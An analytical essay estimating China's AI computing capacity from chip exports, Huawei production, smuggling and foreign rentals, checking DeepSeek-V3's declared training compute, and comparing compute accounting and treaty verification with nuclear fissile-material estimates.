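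Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

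| Stage | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to sell | By 11 May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| Commerce Department approved | By 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Exported (H200 only) | By 14 July 2026 | "Minimal" |
| Nvidia sold to China | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion worth |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | November 2026 | About 600,000 |

At $25,000–40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000–96,000 chips. That is plausible given Reuters' report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. But it is far fewer than the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would have cost at least $15 billion. Other companies may have bought those chips first, Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

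If all 600,000 of these chips crossed into mainland China, they would more than double the computing capacity the country had legally imported by the end of 2025. An analyst who counted licences instead of deliveries would add even more to the estimate.

Licence records can also omit legal purchases. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department acknowledged in May that suspending an earlier rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year.

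### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate of domestic production. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, apparently in 2025, of which Huawei probably made only about half. Huawei's share is larger in H100-equivalents because, by ChinaTalk's figures, its chips average 0.56 each, compared with 0.17 for the other companies' chips.

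Estimates of Huawei's own output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 805,000, and Epoch AI gives 800,000.

Foreign parts may explain some of the gap. A teardown found that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China made the same point in a letter quoted in *Moolenaar* (2025). An official who counted only what Chinese factories could make would get a much lower figure than an analyst who also counted chips assembled from stockpiled parts. The higher figure is the relevant one for the stock equation, because the chips exist regardless of where their parts came from. The lower figure would be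 a better guide to how many chips Huawei can make after the stockpile runs out.

Analysts can calculate an upper limit on output from the number of silicon wafers that Chinese factories process:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the yield is the share of dies that work. Because defects are scattered over the wafer, a larger die is more likely to contain one:

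yield ≈ e<sup>−defect density × die area</sup>

The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give about three times as many working dies.

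SemiAnalysis calculates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. On a conservative estimate, SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. At the assumed defect density, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 2.5 million 910Cs a year, or more than 7 million of the newer chips. Both numbers are far above any estimate of Huawei's output, so wafer supply is probably not the main limit on it.

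High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production more. It consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, and estimates that year's output from the memory available for each type of chip:

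| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

This approach resembles the procurement estimates for North Korea's centrifuges, which also start from a scarce input. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of the total, the figure for the 950PR, comes from a press report on Huawei's plans, so the Journal's report does not independently confirm it.

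The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes a deliberately high 2 million Ascends in 2026, and its estimate is still only 4–5 per cent. The uncertainty over Huawei's output therefore matters for China's total computing capacity but hardly affects its share of the world's.

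Converting Huawei's chips into H100-equivalents adds another error. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 0.77 of an H100, based on its specifications, but CFR reports that DeepSeek's researchers measured its performance at 60 per cent of an H100's. Using their figure would lower ChinaTalk's estimate for domestic production by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made a new estimate for both years.

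| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 46 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million | 6.8 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 5.5 |

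ChinaTalk's range for 2025 is the narrowest, and probably too narrow. The newsletter raised its central estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, and another case of that size would change the estimate again.

Epoch AI used two methods. One starts with chips that indictments and news reports say smugglers diverted or that have gone missing:

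smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. The larger involves Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model also includes the possibility that none did.

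Later evidence about Megaspeed is mixed. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, told Congress on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. But a week earlier, Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips had turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. That makes diversion more likely, but does not show how many chips were involved.

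The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI's central value is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, but the upper end is 60 per cent in a note. Epoch AI's central estimate with this method is 530,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 130,000 would come from known cases at a detection rate of 25 per cent. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 165,000 at 80 per cent.

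The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 20 to 200 sellers in 2025, each generally selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers obtained elsewhere. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging their simulated results. The lower end of the combined range is 290,000, higher than the lower end from either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging narrows a range like this when the errors are independent, but both methods use some of the same news reports and may count some of the same chips. The range may therefore understate the chance that the true amount is below 290,000.

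### Failures and retirements

ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia chips typically last between three and six years. China legally bought about 218,000 H100-equivalents before the export controls of October 2023. All of these would be out of service by the end of 2026 if chips lasted three years, but almost all would still be working if they lasted six.

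This term is therefore between nearly zero and about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or at most 12 per cent of the chips held in China at the end of 2025. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because a country short of chips has good reason to keep old ones running. Smuggled chips, however, may fail sooner because Nvidia does not service them.

### Rented capacity outside China

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate. They include chips in Southeast Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, along with capacity at American, European and other Asian cloud companies. ChinaTalk added a multiplier for unreported rentals. It asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

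ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection is weak when all the chips for a run are in one data centre. The chips constantly exchange data with each other, but they do so inside the building, and only the training data and the finished model have to travel far.

In November 2026 the United States barred its advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that this could reduce Nvidia's revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. At about $34,000 per chip, the price of Megaspeed's imports, the lost revenue would equal sales of 1.3–1.8 million chips, most of them probably much faster than an H100. The forecast of future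 sales may be wrong, but it suggests that Chinese companies were about to rent far more than ChinaTalk's 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

### China's total by the end of 2026

The table gives a rough update of the number of chips held in China, based on the figures for 2026. It uses Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling and assumes that the $2.4 billion of licensed sales was for about 80,000 H200s.

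| Term | To the end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 880,000 (Huawei only) | 1.8 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 80,000 | 540,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 660,000 | No estimate | 660,000 |
| Sum | 2.0 million | 960,000 | 3.0 million |

Subtracting retirements could lower the total to about 2.8 million. Smuggling in 2026, chips from other Chinese makers, and the H200s in Hong Kong would raise it. Huawei's chips take time to install, so fewer would have been running.

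A separate ChinaTalk article provides a partial check on the publication's total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In it, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI companies need to train and run their models, and arrived at about the same figure. The two authors compared notes only after they had finished. The match may still be luck, because Corvino says his method involves more guesswork than counting chips.

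According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's supply article, a speech on a Chinese government website put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million. For 8-bit numbers, it would equal only 0.8 million. It is also unclear whether the figure includes smuggled chips.

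Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing capacity range from 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives just over 5 per cent, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives about 10 per cent for all chips that have ended up in China since 2022, based on customs records and domestic production. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million would be 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, but more than a third of that capacity is rented.

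### Checking DeepSeek-V3's training run

Developers' statements give more detail about individual training runs. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 along with a technical report, which said that training had taken 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips. Outsiders can check this against the size of the model and the amount of data it learned from:

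training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training process corrects it. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

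6 × 37 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The declared chip-hours amount to about 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. An H800's peak 16-bit rate is about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which implies 33 per cent utilisation. This is ordinary for a large training run, so the declaration is consistent.

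The check would catch a large understatement of the chip-hours. If DeepSeek had declared 900,000, the chips would have had to run continuously at their full 16-bit peak. But V3 did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high. Utilisation was only 17 per cent of that peak, which leaves more room for a false figure than 33 per cent would. DeepSeek could have trained on twice as many tokens in the same time without exceeding 33 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but the number of tokens, like the chip-hours, is the company's own claim.

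### How many chips DeepSeek has

The number of chips a developer owns cannot be calculated from the chip-hours used in a training run, because more chips could finish the same run sooner. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s, on which its run would have taken about 57 days. The same run would have taken six days on 20,000 chips and one day on the roughly 116,000 H800s that China legally bought.

SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as those it used to train its V3 model, roughly 24 times the number it declared for that run. Both figures could be right, because the declaration covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments. If the company had 50,000 chips running all year, the V3 run would have taken up 0.6 per cent of their time.

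A leaked statement from 2026 has the same limitation. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series. The comparison is reasonable, since 16,000 Huawei chips at 0.59–0.77 H100-equivalents each equal 9,000–12,000 H100s, and 4,000 of Nvidia's B200s equal about 10,000. But the calculation does not show that DeepSeek received the chips, and the leaked figure leaves out any Nvidia chips the company still had.

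Statements about how a developer uses its chips can also be vague. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of its later model V4. That could mean the main training run or a much smaller later stage, and Huawei did not say which in its announcement. The difference matters because DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

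### Closed models released in 2026

Estimates of training compute have become scarce for closed models released in 2026. Their developers rarely publish the number of parameters, tokens or chip-hours, and outsiders cannot count the parameters of a model they can use only over the internet. Analysts have to work from the hardware instead, but they cannot tell from it how much of the chips' time went into training.

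## How the two kinds of estimate compare

To estimate fissile material or computing power, an analyst observes a site, converts its activity into output, allows for undiscovered sites, and works out what the total could be used for. The table shows how much each step could change the result, measured as the upper end of a range divided by the lower end.

| Step | Plutonium | HEU | Computing power |
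|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the site | 1.4 for average heat | 1.3 for the number of centrifuges, or 7 before the 2024 photographs | 2.0 for IT power |
| Converting activity into output | 1.2 for grams per megawatt-day | 1.3 for SWU per machine, 1.25 for SWU per kilogram | 5.2 for chip type, 1.7 for utilisation, 1.3 for time in use |
| Accounting for hidden sites | Up to 1.3, for plutonium hidden before 1992 | 1.1 in 2021, from comparing purchases with known halls | 2.6 for the share of world capacity in Epoch AI's database |
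| Converting the stock into capability | 1.4 for plutonium per weapon | 1.7 for HEU per weapon | About 20 for the compute needed a year from now |

Multiplying all the factors would exaggerate the uncertainty, because errors rarely all go the same way. If they are independent, they combine roughly as

combined factor = e<sup>√(sum of the squared logarithms of the factors)</sup>

For the first two steps, this gives about 1.5 for plutonium, and for HEU 1.5 with the photographs and 7.2 without them. All three are close to the published error bands. For a single data centre, the result is 2.5 if the analyst knows the type of chip and 6.6 if not. Identifying the chips therefore reduces the uncertainty in a computing estimate, as the photographs did for HEU, but by less.

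### Heat and electricity

The plutonium estimate is narrow even though the reactor's power is hard to observe. The 5 MWe reactor's average power in its sixth cycle could have been anywhere from 5 to 20 MW. Cooling equipment probably indicates a data centre's power better than a warm river indicates a reactor's.

The advantage comes from the step that converts heat into an amount of plutonium. The 5 MWe reactor produces about 0.9 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, and the ELWR produces about 0.49 g. Better engineering could not raise the yield to 9 g, because each fission releases only two or three neutrons. With a megawatt-day of electricity, the chips at Huawei's Wuhu site can perform about 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and Google's at Lake Mariner about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and each new generation of chips raises the number. A reactor's type is also visible from outside and stays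 the same for decades, whereas an owner can replace the chips in a building without changing its appearance.

### What lasts and what goes out of date

Only about 0.1 per cent of plutonium-239 decays in 30 years, so mistakes about old production still affect current estimates. The dispute over the 1989 shutdown still adds several kilograms of uncertainty to a stock of about 40 kg.

Mistakes about old chips matter less each year because the total stock is growing. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity calculated from chip sales grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to November 2026. At that rate, an error equal to 30 per cent of this year's stock would be 12 per cent of next year's and 4 per cent of the following year's.

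Capacity for agentic inference, or running models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew by a factor of 4.6 over the same period. An analyst who counted only peak speed would have missed more than half of that increase. The right measure depends on what the rival wants to do with the chips.

The graphite in a reactor holds a record of its past output, but chips hold no comparable record unless their designers build one in. The results of past computing survive only in trained models. Anyone who obtains a model can copy it, so a state may have a capable model without having trained it. A state could also obtain HEU from abroad, as Israel may have done, but then the supplier would have less.

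### How fast compute requirements fall

The amount of material in a weapon changes slowly as designs improve. The computation needed for a given AI capability falls much faster, because developers keep finding better training methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as the operations needed with the old method divided by those needed with the new one, for the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies this gain by the operations performed to get a model's "effective compute":

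effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of about 3 a year from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This last estimate is for running finished models, whereas Epoch AI's is for training them, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

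*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a theoretical model and data from two families of open models to estimate a factor of about 3.5.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It uses only models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model, fits a trend for each capability level, and averages the trends using subjective weights.

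| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Operations needed in two years for what takes 10<sup>26</sup> now |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Factor of 2.8 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| *The Price of Progress* | Factor of 3 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Factor of 3.5 | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Amodei | Factor of 4 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| MIRI | Factor of 60 | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

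In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author argued that a few outliers did not explain the result, because three capability levels without them still gave factors of 16 to 26. The author also thinks the estimate is too low because it leaves out closed models whose training compute is unknown.

A factor of 60 is still hard to believe as a lasting rate. After two years at that rate, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model with less than a hundredth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Some of the reduction may also come from training on the outputs of stronger models. But the estimate measures how much less computation later developers need to repeat what others have done, so it is relevant to a rival that is catching up. A factor of 3 or 4 is more appropriate for a rival trying to be first.

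The factor of 20 in the first table depends almost entirely on MIRI's estimate. The other four differ by a factor of only 1.4, which would grow to about 2 over two years.

Forethought also asks whether these gains depend on scale. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, rates of improvement measured on the largest models will overstate how much a small hidden cluster can achieve.

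### Using computers in another country

More than a third of the computing capacity in ChinaTalk's total is in data centres abroad. Chinese companies rent this capacity and can download the results, whereas a state would have to bring home the spent fuel or the separated plutonium to benefit from a foreign reactor.

Renting also makes it harder to tell whose capacity a building represents. Shah and Feldman (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, report that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same commercial data centres. Even a perfect estimate of such a building's power would not show how much computing each country's companies had.

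### Why data centres resemble centrifuge halls

Floor area and cooling equipment show how large a centrifuge hall or data centre is, but not what machines it contains or how its owner uses it. If North Korea's centrifuges have aluminium rotors, HEU estimates would be about four times too high, and a wrong guess about chip type could cause a similar error in an estimate of computing power.

Analysts use supply-chain evidence for both centrifuges and chips. To estimate smuggling, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered the data unreliable, and several sellers may have been offering the same chips.

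But large-scale computing is much harder to hide than enrichment. A centrifuge hall with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year could make enough HEU for at least one weapon annually while using less than 0.1 MW. That much power would run only about 100 H100s, which would need more than two years to train DeepSeek-V3 at the utilisation DeepSeek achieved.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre would have to be to escape detection. The next table combines its findings with the number of operations a data centre of each size could perform in a year at 40 per cent utilisation.

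| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations a year | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Large cooling plant, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Cooling towers unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Fits in a 12-metre container |

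Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one image classifier, which identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. They think that if the owner is hiding the site, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

Whether a small cluster matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would hardly change an estimate of China's total computing power. But some proposed treaties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and 100 H100s in a container could reach that limit in less than ten months. Other proposals set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>, which 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach.

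The number of chips made worldwide gives a rough upper limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures showing that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but only 15 per cent to a particular facility. They think many of the remaining 4.5 million are also traceable, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. This limit is weak, since a million chips would fill ten of the largest sites in the table. But nobody can calculate a similar worldwide limit for centrifuges, because a state can build them in its own workshops.

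Estimates of a rival's current computing power resemble those for HEU more than those for plutonium. In both cases, most of the uncertainty comes from the number and type of machines, and physics does not fix how much they produce for a given amount of power. Data centres are more visible than enrichment plants, though, and many owners disclose what they have, which helps compute estimates. Neither nuclear material is a close comparison for estimating what a rival could do with its chips in a few years.

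### Baker's case for nuclear-style accounting

Verifying an agreement differs from estimating a rival's stock without its help, because inspectors have access and the state must declare what it owns. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that nuclear accounting could be a model for AI chips. He limits the claim to training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and says this approach depends on preparations not yet made.

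Under the system he describes, each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and states would report where it was. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. If an owner had secretly removed a share *f* of the chips, a random sample of *n* would include at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 5 per cent of a site's declared chips were missing, a sample of 60 would reveal the shortfall about 95 per cent of the time, whether the site had declared 10,000 chips or 100,000. But the sample can include only declared chips, so it would not reveal any the state had never reported. To find those, Baker suggests monitoring chip factories, tracking purchases of data-centre equipment, using satellites and inspecting suspicious sites.

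Nuclear history shows why the undeclared chips matter. The IAEA's original inspection system concentrated on declared facilities. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in buildings next to places that inspectors visited, and North Korea declared its reactor but not its enrichment plants. After inspectors discovered Iraq's programme in 1991, the agency gained wider powers in states that agreed to them. Baker finds no known major failures of this stronger system, but acknowledges that violations could have gone undetected.

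He expects three main obstacles: fears that inspections would expose secrets, the direct costs, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. To reduce them, he recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without revealing their owners' data and software, and starting with a limited system that states could strengthen later. He also notes that centrifuges release distinctive particles that inspectors can sample, while chips leave no obvious equivalent.

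### Objections to the comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a mid-2025 commentary, argues that AI has no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips.

Chips may currently be easier to control than the commentary suggests. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain each depend on only one to three companies. The dual-use nuclear goods whose exports the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Huawei's output in 2026 is also expected to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The argument about algorithms is more serious, because controlling factories would not stop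 algorithmic progress from reducing the computing power that a given capability requires.

AI Frontiers also argues that a state gains a special status as soon as it has a nuclear weapon, while the value of AI increases gradually. This affects how accurate an estimate needs to be. North Korea would still have nuclear weapons if an estimate of its HEU were off by a factor of two. World AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year, so a similar error could make a rival look a year ahead or behind.

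*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by AI in advance. This is a good objection to judging a model's capabilities from the number of chips used to train it, but not to counting the chips.

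Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, for example by showing which policies would fail. This finding supports studying nuclear history, but it does not show that chip accounts would be accurate. She also cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They warn that releasing a trained model could undermine the controls.

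### Proposals for chip registers

Several recent proposals would start with a register of chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier, listing it in a register, and tracking it as it changes hands. *OHGOOD*, which cites Baker's system, proposes an international non-profit body to record chips and their owners. Such a register could quickly cover most of the world's computing capacity, because five cloud companies owned more than two-thirds of it in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

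A register of chip owners would not show what the chips were doing. Data-centre operators could also keep records of their work, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that operators could probably falsify brief summaries. More detailed records would include a model's training data, settings and intermediate versions, so that inspectors could repeat part of the training and compare the results.

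*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that combines chip tracking with limits on the size of training runs. The paper describes the plan as technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but expects better AI development methods to weaken it. A similar draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require states to gather their chips at declared sites. Article V of the draft assumes that intelligence agencies already know where the large data centres are, and Article VII lists ways to check what the chips are doing, such as measuring power and repeating declared work elsewhere.

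Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that they focus more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones or controlling new production. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Those chips would eventually fail, whereas plutonium hidden before a declaration would remain usable indefinitely.

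Falling compute requirements could outweigh those failures for years. Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100s and half of them still worked four years later. If requirements had fallen by a factor of 3 each year, the remaining 5,000 could do work that would take about 400,000 H100s today. They would be a tiny share of the world's computing power, but the state could still use them to break a treaty that banned a particular capability.
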